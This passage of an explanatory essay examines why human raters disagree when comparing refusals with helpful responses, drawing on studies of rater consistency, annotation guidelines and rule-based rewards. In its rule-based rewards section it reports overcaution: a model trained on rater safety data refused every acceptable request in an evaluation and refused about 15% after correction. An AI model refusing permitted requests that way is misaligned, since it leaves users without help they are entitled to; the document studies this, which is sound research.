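How often participants agree with the Model Spec doesn't show how often they agree with each other. Two people who each side with it on 80% of the same comparisons could agree with each other on anything from 60% to 100% of them. OpenAI says that disagreements among participants reveal value tradeoffs and cultural divides, but leaves studying them to future research. The company has released the data, and if the release shows which rankings came from the same participant, researchers could check whether people who rank refusals highly for some requests also do so for others.

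### How much lasting caution could explain

Even a clear result from such a test would leave open how many splits lasting caution causes. Lasting caution makes up a fifth of the variance in the imaginary raters' leans, yet their refusal totals over many pairs would clearly separate cautious people from permissive ones. If each rater judged two sets of 50 evenly balanced refusal pairs, the number of refusals chosen in one set would correlate with the number in the other at about 0.88, because the other influences largely average out.

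Yet these raters take the same side on two individual pairs only about 56% of the time. If all raters had the same lasting caution, evenly balanced pairs would still divide them evenly, and a pair on which 69% chose the refusal would move only to 71%. The real share could be larger or smaller than a fifth, and estimating it requires comparing individual votes on refusal pairs as well as raters' totals.

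## The view that many raters have no settled preference

Lasting attitudes can explain a split only if raters would vote the same way again. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many would. In their paper, also circulated as *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, they argue that developers should check whether votes reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. Suppose two of the four raters of the coup game have no opinion and pick a response only to finish the task. If the votes then divide evenly, developers learn little about anyone's values from the split, and a record of both sides would mostly preserve noise.

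### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the coup game.

| Kind | What lies behind the answer | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but the task demands an answer | Clicks on either response to move on | Ask the same question again later |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Prefers the refusal after thinking of real plots, or the helpful response after thinking of strategy games | Ask the same question in different words |
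| Measurement artifact | The task or the rater's handling of it goes wrong | Skims the refusal and takes it for an answer | Look for illogical answers, or for groups that understand the question differently |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude | Prefers the refusal every time, out of concern about political violence | Check that the answer survives repetition and rewording, and fits the rater's related opinions and behaviour |

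The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that, on many policy issues, many people's answers to the same question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Later researchers concluded that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results shift sharply when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. MultiPref's raters could declare a tie, but a tie means the responses are equally good, not that the rater has no view.

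The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference only when asked for it. In his earlier experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. The political scientist John Zaller suggested that such reversals happen because people hold many relevant considerations at once and answer from whichever are on their minds. So a rater could sincerely prefer a refusal one day and a helpful response to the same request another day.

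In practice, the tests don't cleanly separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes. A constructed preference can change between Monday and Friday even if the wording stays the same, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that repetition alone can't distinguish it from a non-attitude. To classify real answers, they also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the item. The distinction matters less for the model of a split, because both kinds add to passing noise (e).

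### Identical items with different scores

Their first evidence comes from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number.

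Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136, about 20% of the similar pairs they examined, but only 65 of these involved identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response better. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55% of nearly 44,000 similar pairs. But PRISM participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, so those pairs are probably mostly different responses to the same prompt, and the task was meant to collect different scores for those.

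The team therefore narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35.

| Classification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would explain it. They call a case a constructed preference if someone could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. When a model asked whether Kanye is a good role model said it had no strong opinion, one rater gave this both 87 and 54. The answer may have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In another case, a model suggested dropping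 the subject of slavery and racism, and received 90 and 59. These two examples are the closest to refusals, but the scores are for single responses. A rater whose scores for both responses in a pair fall by 30 points still prefers the same one.

The 57% covers only the 44 cases that the team selected for inconsistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. To do so, they would need to know how many identical items PRISM's raters scored consistently. The 25 non-attitudes would make up 25% of the repeated items if the dataset contains 100 in all, but 2.5% if it contains 1,000.

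Some of the 44 repetitions may have appeared on the screen together rather than at different times. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model together, and the model could produce the same text twice. One rater thanked the model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned tips on "better investing your money". The model is unlikely to have written that sentence again in a separate conversation, so the rater probably saw both copies at once.

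A score of 50 may also not reflect a judgment, because Kirk and colleagues report a spike at 50 from participants who didn't move the slider. Someone who saw the same reply twice might score one copy and leave the other at 50. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print contain a score of exactly 50, including the one with the prompt "Hello".

### The same request in different words

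Ghafouri and colleagues could not test rewording with PRISM, so they used the harm ratings of 150 requests that Li and colleagues collected for PluriHarms. Those ratings don't include any refusal pairs either.

The team found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons of a rater's two scores for a pair, the scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 apart 16.7% of the time. The averages for each pair are more informative.

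| Subject of the pair | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor pair produced the most extreme case, a rater who gave one wording 100 and the other 0. But the first wording also scored 14.9 points higher on average. It includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the second is a request for a plan to maximise power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. If raters broadly agree that one wording is worse, they may be reacting consistently to a real difference between the requests.

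The app pair is better evidence of unsettled judgment. Its averages are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of raters scored the two requests over 30 points apart, some favoring one and some the other. Those raters could still have had a settled reason for the difference. One request comes from a security researcher who won't exploit the weaknesses, and the other from a student who wants detailed steps, so someone who distrusts students would score them differently every time. The Goldman Sachs pair was so plainly harmless that raters had little reason to score its two requests differently. Judgments seem to be least stable in the middle of the scale, where borderline requests lie.

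In the other four pairs, the team thought one request was clearly worse. Raters scored the supposedly milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. But a single researcher decided which request was worse, and some choices are debatable. The highest reversal rate, 11.2%, came from a pair of questions about household objects that people use to injure themselves. In the supposedly milder question, the user claims to want to avoid the risks. A rater who sees that claim as a pretext could sincerely consider that question worse.

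Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs, and two of them (about 13%) changed their answers by 15 points or more. The sample is too small to add much evidence.

### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

The finding most directly relevant to refusals is that inconsistent raters seemed more tolerant of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues split PluriHarms raters at the median of a measure they call the inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average, and across raters the ratio correlated with average harm ratings at −0.65. They conclude that pooling everyone's ratings gives unstable, permissive judgments as much weight as consistent ones.

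This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. PluriHarms raters never saw a request twice, and the team had only a few reworded pairs. It instead used three language models to sort the requests into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

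Each random set contains as many requests as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored requests within a theme more similarly than requests picked at random, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of stable preferences. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak preferences or none.

A rater who scores nearly everything near the top of the scale has less room to vary, which could create a link between strictness and apparent consistency. Dividing by the rater's own baseline partly corrects for this. If two raters give the same pattern of scores, but one spreads them from 0 to 100 and the other only from 80 to 100, both of the second rater's variances are smaller by the same factor, so the ratio is the same for both raters.

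But the correction fails if strict raters bunch their scores within themes and not across the whole set. Suppose 100 of 150 requests belong to harm themes and 50 are harmless. A strict rater gives 90 to all 100 and 10 to the rest. A permissive rater gives 90 only to the more dangerous half of each theme and 10 to everything else. The strict rater's average harm rating is about 63 and the permissive rater's is about 37. Both sets of scores have the same overall variance, so the baselines are equal. But the strict rater's scores never vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0, while the permissive rater's is slightly above 1. Even if both raters repeated the task and gave each request the same score as before, the permissive rater would look much less consistent.

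The permissive rater in this example is distinguishing between requests within each theme. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests, so someone who objects to a request for a gun-smuggling guide but not to a question about buying a gun legally will get a higher ratio than someone who objects to both. The correlation of −0.65 may therefore arise because strict people make fewer distinctions of this kind, rather than because permissive people are unsure what they think.

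Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labelled it harmful if at least three scored it on the harmful side of 50. According to the appendix, 17 labels changed when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, removing inconsistent raters changed 11% of the labels. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

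Even 11% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Many PluriHarms requests have average scores near 50, so a different draw of five raters could change their labels by chance. The team doesn't report how many labels change when a random half of the raters is removed. Any filter that keeps the stricter raters would also move borderline requests across the cutoff. A developer who applied this filter to refusal data might think they were removing noise when they were removing people who favour helpful responses.

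### Inattention and raters' traits

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained scored clear-cut requests sensibly. Carelessness, they argue, should have affected these obvious cases as well as the reworded pairs. They add that in PRISM the kind of inconsistency depended on the content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, while three of the four on value-laden topics were constructed preferences.

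The PRISM pattern is weak evidence because the team classified each inconsistency by the type of content, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting would almost certainly have been labeled a non-attitude. The PluriHarms reply is stronger, although a careful rater can still misread one request in 150. A small misreading can also affect the rating of a borderline request more than that of an obvious one, since the rater may overlook the phrase that makes the request acceptable.

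Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics, experience of online toxicity and other traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio among 97 raters. Differences between harm themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for about 11%. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent raters by their background, though they can't rule out small effects. The result is limited in the same way as the ratio itself, because themes that contain a wider range of requests would produce higher ratios even if every rater's judgments were stable.

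### Repeating a preference pair

A direct test would show the same refusal pair to the same rater twice, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how models should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called the response only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The researchers then restricted their main tests to strong preferences.

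The 68% is compatible with two explanations. The first is that 36% of answers may come from fixed preferences while the other 64% are random, with half of the random answers matching by chance (36% + 32% = 68%). Most answers would then be non-attitudes. The second is that every participant may lean towards one response in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, so that two answers match with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Every answer would then come from a real but imperfectly expressed preference. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask participants about each pair more than twice, because the fixed preferences in the first would produce unbroken runs of the same answer much more often.

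People can give repeatable answers when the question is easier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, since different raters were also within a point of each other about 80% of the time, and a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie. Still, the contrast with preference ratings suggests that erratic use of rating scales doesn't fully explain why people's preferences are inconsistent.

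Broad opinions about AI also seem to last. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited their statements when given the option, but mostly in small ways. Endorsing an old statement is easier than producing the same one again, and a person can believe for years that AI should be helpful and avoid harm without knowing what that implies for the coup game.

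The same experiment found much less consistency in particular judgments. Participants talked with four models, then both scored and ranked them. They ranked their highest-scoring model first in only 68.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Ties in the scores may explain some of the mismatches, but participants were judging the same conversations in the same sitting, and nearly a third of the time their favourite depended on how the researchers asked. This inconsistency resembles the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gambles.

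Raters also show signs of indecision while they vote. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what raters read by blurring the text of 1,000 preference pairs and having them uncover it with the mouse. Three people judged each pair for helpfulness. They agreed less often when they took longer and moved between the prompt and responses more times before choosing, which de Langis and colleagues attribute to uncertainty. But they agreed more often when they reread a response, so it is hard to separate hesitation from care. Raters also tended to skip the later parts of responses. If a response begins helpfully but withholds the crucial details near the end, a rater's vote could depend on how far they read.

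### What repetition can and can't show

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeated judgments add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, which would be enough to measure the stability of a large group but not of an individual. For someone who gives the same answer 75% of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

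If raters judged the same refusal pairs twice, their agreement with their own earlier choices would need the same correction for chance as agreement between two raters. Someone who picks the helpful response 90% of the time without reading either one will match their earlier choice in 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

A rater who fails a retest may still have had a preference, since people can change their minds for good reasons or find two responses almost equally good. A rater can also pass every retest without answering the intended question, by consistently misreading "helpful". For example, a rater who takes the word to include keeping users out of trouble might prefer the refusal in the coup game at every repetition, yet switch once someone explained what the guidelines meant. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters and testing whether different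 groups respond differently to the same items.

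## The view that unclear instructions cause the splits

Raters may also split because they are answering different questions. If the guidelines ask for the "better" response, each rater has to decide how much risk a given amount of help is worth. Two raters can then agree about everything in the responses and still vote differently, and both can repeat their votes in a retest. On this view, developers could prevent many splits by telling raters exactly what to judge.

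### One refusal pair, three questions

In the coup game example, the winner depends on the question.

| Question | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | The helpful response | It begins to design the game |
| Which response is less harmful? | The refusal | It gives a real plotter nothing |
| Which response is better overall? | Either | It depends how much weight the rater gives to harm |

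Suppose all raters agree that the helpful response is 3 points better on helpfulness and the refusal is 2 points better on harmlessness. A rater who gives harmlessness a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w prefers the refusal if 2w > 3(1 − w), that is, if w is above 0.6. A rater with w = 0.5 therefore chooses the helpful response and one with w = 0.7 chooses the refusal, even though they agree on both point differences.

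Guidelines that fixed the weight would end this split. If they leave it open, raters probably fall back on their own attitudes, so unclear instructions and lasting caution can both contribute to the split. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that underspecified instructions may force raters to rely on personal biases, which can make a model overly cautious. Changing the instructions can help separate the two causes, because clearer instructions should make the same raters split less often.

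Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to individual preferences, but their method could hardly have identified unclear guidelines as a cause. Their list of ten causes includes ambiguous requests but not ambiguous guidelines. Reading a pair of responses may show what raters disagreed about, but not how they understood the task.

### Anthropic's two tasks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design in which Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm rather than asking crowdworkers for an overall verdict. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harm set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The initial batch contained 44,000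 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harm comparisons.

The more helpful of two responses is often also the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. So if some raters in a dataset take "better" to mean "more helpful" and others take it to mean "less harmful", they could disagree more often than if they voted at random.

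Bai and colleagues let Anthropic's crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than for their agreement with anyone else. In a later comparison of about 320 judgments, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor.

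The 63% doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. This design also can't show whether separate questions reduce disagreement, because the two tasks used different requests and nobody gave an overall verdict on the same pairs.

### InstructGPT's changing priorities

OpenAI kept a single ranking for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, but changed the ranking criteria between training and evaluation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluations, the guidelines put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. A rater who followed both versions could choose the helpful response to the coup game in training and the refusal in evaluation, even if their own views stayed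 the same.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions. One was whether a response contained violent content, which a rater can check without imagining who sent the request. Others were whether it denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

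### What screening does to agreement

OpenAI also chose its raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and ranked responses by quality. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also scored the responses candidates wrote to sensitive requests, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge.

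Such screening is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on training with human feedback, lists agreement with other raters and with experts as two standard criteria, and notes that agreement can stay low even after screening.

Even when screening raises agreement, the dispute may remain. Suppose that 70 of 100 candidates put helpfulness first and 30 put safety first. On a refusal pair where the two priorities conflict, two randomly chosen candidates agree about 58% of the time. If the researchers put helpfulness first and hire only the candidates who match their answers, agreement rises to 100%. The 30 rejected candidates still think the refusal is better, as do any users who share their priorities, but the data don't include those candidates' votes.

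High agreement among screened raters can therefore mean that they understood the instructions or that the developer hired like-minded people. Screening would be expected to raise agreement, but InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening may have had little effect on ordinary comparisons, or one group may have judged harder material than the other.

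### Separate questions about the same responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that the question put to raters matters. The team at Peking University had crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses to each request once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a request about how to become a serial killer, an organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness, so a rater can record both judgments without choosing between them.

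For comparison, the team had responses from the project's first round relabelled with only a single overall preference. The table shows the results alongside those of the two earlier projects.

| Project | Who is compared | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | More helpful, or more harmful | About 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters | Overall ranking | 72.6% |
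| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters | Overall ranking | 77.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Overall preference | 61.65% |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness | 69.00% |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Safety | 66.53% |

Only the last three rows are a fair comparison, because the projects used different requests, models and raters. Disagreement was 38% on the overall question, but 31% on helpfulness and 33% on safety. Separate questions also brought crowdworkers closer to the researchers, who approved at least 90% of the separate labels they checked but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

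A fairly small group of raters who read the instructions differently could produce this gap. Suppose two raters agree 68% of the time when they answer the same question and 50% of the time when they answer different ones. If 22% of raters understand "better" differently from the rest, about a third of rater pairs will be answering different questions, and overall agreement will fall to about 62%.

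However, weighing help against harm may be harder than judging either alone, and harder judgments tend to be noisier. The gap could then appear even if all raters understood the overall question the same way. The comparison also covers all kinds of response pairs, so the effect on refusal pairs could be larger or smaller.

Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that crowdworkers might struggle to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as unrelated, so the team wrote two guides with explanations and examples. It also hired about 70 of some 200 candidates, and each person hired had to match at least 90% of an answer key. Two people who each match 90% of the same key must agree with each other on at least 80% of it. Since agreement in the actual work was well below 80%, the test items were probably easier or of a different kind.

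Most of the remaining disagreement therefore survived both screening and separate questions. The developer still has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for help. Dai and colleagues train one model to score helpfulness and a second, the cost model, to score harm. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. If the average exceeds the limit, a penalty for harm grows. The team set the limit at 0 in the first round and at a stricter −3 in the next two. The developers' limit determined the weight given to harm, so raters no longer had to choose it.

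*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also finds that models trained on separate judgments clearly outperform those trained on a single preference. That result is a good reason to collect separate judgments, but it doesn't show that the raters agreed about what the models should refuse.

### Guidelines for labelling Llama 2's refusals

Written guidelines can reduce disagreement about what a response does. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models treat people differently according to their names. They gave the models incomplete sentences such as "Mohammed got into the plane to" and sorted the outputs into six categories:

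- answer
- partial answer
- failure to answer
- refusal
- harmful refusal, in which the refusal itself implies a stereotype
- harmful answer

The researchers sorted the outputs themselves. Two of them labelled each output, and a third settled disagreements. They wrote their guidelines after labelling some of the outputs. For the 7B model, the smallest Llama 2 model they tested, disagreement was about 8% before the guidelines and about 3% afterwards.

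The drop is only indirect evidence about preferences, because deciding whether a response is a refusal is different from deciding whether it should have been one. The most common disagreements were between a partial answer and a failure to answer (93 cases), an answer and a partial answer (66), and a refusal and a harmful refusal (45). A definition can settle whether a sentence with an unfilled blank counts as a partial answer, but it won't change someone's mind about whether the model should discuss coups.

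The labellers were also experienced and had little room to improve. If each of them used the categories in the same proportions as the final labels for the 7B model, 8% disagreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.81, and 3% to about 0.93, both far above MultiPref's 0.27. The two percentages also cover different outputs, and the labellers gained experience and discussed cases as they worked, so the guidelines may not explain all of the drop in disagreement.

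Some disagreements were about whether a response was offensive rather than about definitions. One model wrote that a man named Tanaka had been too busy "with his job as a ninja" to visit Lebanon. A labeller with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, while a North African labeller did not. Chehbouni and colleagues take this as a reason to use diverse labellers.

### Rule-based rewards

In OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues replaced many of the raters' judgments with written rules. They describe several problems with rater data on refusals. For example, when ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

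In a more serious failure, the first model trained on the raters' safety data refused every request in the evaluation that it should have answered. Raters were told to collect varied responses, but not how often to include a low-ranked refusal among the responses to an acceptable request. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make it score refusals of acceptable requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The team fixed the problem by adding a bad refusal to every set of responses to an acceptable request.

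This failure didn't depend on disagreement among the raters, who knew the policy well, had been labelling similar requests for months, and could have agreed on every ranking. Instructions can therefore cause over-refusal through the examples they lead raters to collect, even without causing raters to disagree.

Rule-based rewards begin with two written policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy says which type of response each category should receive: a brief refusal, a more empathetic refusal for people at risk of self-harm, or an answer. The team then breaks each type into simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A simplified version of the ranking looks like this:

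| Rank | If the model should refuse | If the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Declines without judging the user | Answers completely and accurately |
| Less good | Declines but judges the user | Answers only in part |
| Unacceptable | Answers at least part of the request | Does not answer |

A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Mu and colleagues found that language models do this more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The largest grader matched the researchers' own labels 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%. Training then uses a combined reward:

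total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. The team chooses the weights automatically so that ideal responses score highest, less good ones lower, and unacceptable ones lowest.

Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2.0 for the helpful response to the coup game and 0.5 for the refusal. If the policy is to refuse, weights of −2 for answering and +2 for declining change the totals to 0 and 2.5. If the policy is to answer, the opposite weights change them to 4.0 and −1.5. The grader only checks whether each response answers or declines, and the policy determines which one scores higher.

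Mu and colleagues compared three models. Team members who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data or method | Responses without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and raters' safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

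Over-refusal was about 15% in the model trained on raters' safety data, even after the team had corrected that data, and about 3% in the model trained with rules. The model trained with rules also produced a little more disallowed content. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, the automatic checks found disallowed content in 4.0% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on raters' data and 30.7% for the model trained on helpfulness alone.

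These results show that rules can bring a model closer to a chosen policy. Mu and colleagues didn't measure how often their raters disagreed, so the results don't show how many splits came from unclear instructions. They also evaluated the models against their own view of what the policy required, so a person who rejected the policy might have preferred a different model.

### Model graders need rules too

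Using a language model to judge responses leaves open what "better" means. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic project, used human comparisons only for helpfulness when training its initial models, and relied on AI feedback for harmlessness. Mu and colleagues object that some of its written principles were general, such as choosing the less harmful response, and left the AI to decide what counts as harmful.

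Without specific rules, a grader can favour one side in disputes that divide people. Zhang and colleagues had their general-purpose judge compare complying responses with refusals in cases where MultiPref's raters had split. It chose the complying response in 68% of cases, the refusal in 18%, and a tie in the rest. On all 21 divisive WildBench prompts that involved this kind of dispute, the benchmark's own automatic judge chose the complying response.

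The general judge's ratings of refusals also differed from the rules used by Mu and colleagues. Refusals that clearly stated the model's inability to help usually lost (71% losses against 22% wins), and those that criticised the user usually won (65% wins against 25% losses). Under the rule-based system, an ideal refusal includes a brief statement of inability, and criticism counts against it. Developers who replace raters with a language model could therefore train opposite habits, depending on the rules they give it.

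More recent projects use written rules to settle more of the decision. In its 2025 public survey, OpenAI gave the language model that ranked responses the Model Spec to follow. Human raters have also received stricter instructions. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies separate questions to models that handle images, tells raters to ignore safety and moral concerns when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. A refusal without further explanation must get 0, while a detailed response should score fairly high even if it raises ethical concerns.

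Under these guidelines, raters should agree that the helpful response to the coup game is more helpful than a bare refusal. The rule produces this agreement by excluding one meaning of "helpful". A rater who believes that a good assistant sometimes helps by declining can express that view only through the safety rating.

### Who writes the rules

Critics of this approach can argue that rules only move the disagreement to whoever writes them. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on policies, and they treat the design of those policies, which is the hardest part for borderline requests, as outside their study. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the raters', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases.

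Strict rules can also lead raters to agree on the wrong answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence whose detailed coding scheme produced high agreement among raters, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

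Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much they depend on a person's own beliefs. If raters disagree about how many words a document contains, someone has made a mistake that should be fixed, but disagreement about whether a statement is sexist is information worth keeping because the judgment draws on personal experience. Rating refusals involves both kinds of task. Whether a response contains an apology is close to a matter of fact, but whether the model should have refused is often a matter of values. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot to check whether clearer instructions resolve the disagreements or whether raters still have to use their own judgment.

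Even a detailed policy leaves room for interpretation. In the example policy that Mu and colleagues used, the model should refuse requests for criminal advice but answer requests about crime that involve news reports, historical summaries and similar contexts. The section on self-harm explicitly allows fiction, such as a story in which the main character dies by suicide, but the section on crime doesn't mention fiction. Careful readers could disagree about whether the coup game is an acceptable depiction of crime or a request for a plan.

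Differences of this kind may have affected the training data. People and an automatic system each labeled the same 5,871 training requests with the type of response they should receive. The human label matched the system's 85% of the time when the system chose an answer, 90% when it chose a brief refusal, and 96% when it chose an empathetic refusal. Overall, the labels differed on roughly 12% of requests, or about 700. Some of these differences are probably errors by people or the system, but others may come from defensible readings of the same policy.

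Defenders of written rules can reply that people are able to inspect and dispute them. A critic who notices that a written policy leaves out fiction can propose a sentence to cover it, but if a rater privately treats "harmless" as "never mentions violence", nobody may notice until the trained model starts refusing. Mu and colleagues add that a correction to a rule applies to all the data at once, whereas changing the instructions for raters may require discarding old labels and collecting new ones.

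This reply depends on developers publishing the rules they actually use. Mu and colleagues published a simplified policy and said it didn't reflect any real one. The Model Spec is easier to challenge because OpenAI has published it and compared the judgments it implies with the public's, though the company still decides what to do about the disagreements it finds.

An experiment could show how much of the splitting comes from instructions. Researchers would give the same refusal pairs to three randomly assigned groups of raters. One group would choose the better response, the second would judge helpfulness and harm separately, and the third would receive a specific rule, such as "answer requests about crime in fiction unless the details would work in real life". The third group would probably agree more often, but partly because they were following a rule, so the researchers would also need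 to ask them whether they thought it was right. If those raters chose the same responses but disagreed about the rule, the instructions would have hidden a difference in values.

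## Whether users and paid raters lean in opposite directions

Developers also learn from people who receive no detailed guidelines. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, visitors enter a request, compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The designer of the coup game would be the only person voting on the responses to their own request. Refusals usually lose these votes, while in some datasets made by paid raters, refusals of dangerous requests usually win. The datasets also differ in what people asked for and in the question they answered when they judged the responses, so these results alone aren't enough to conclude that users want permissive models and paid raters want cautious ones.

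### Finding what predicts a vote

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features of a response might matter. They first removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

Their method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature to capture one recurring contrast, such as bullet points versus paragraphs. The feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality.

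At this stage a feature is only a number. To describe it in words, the team showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what distinguished the responses. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the team dropped descriptions whose results didn't correlate significantly with the feature.

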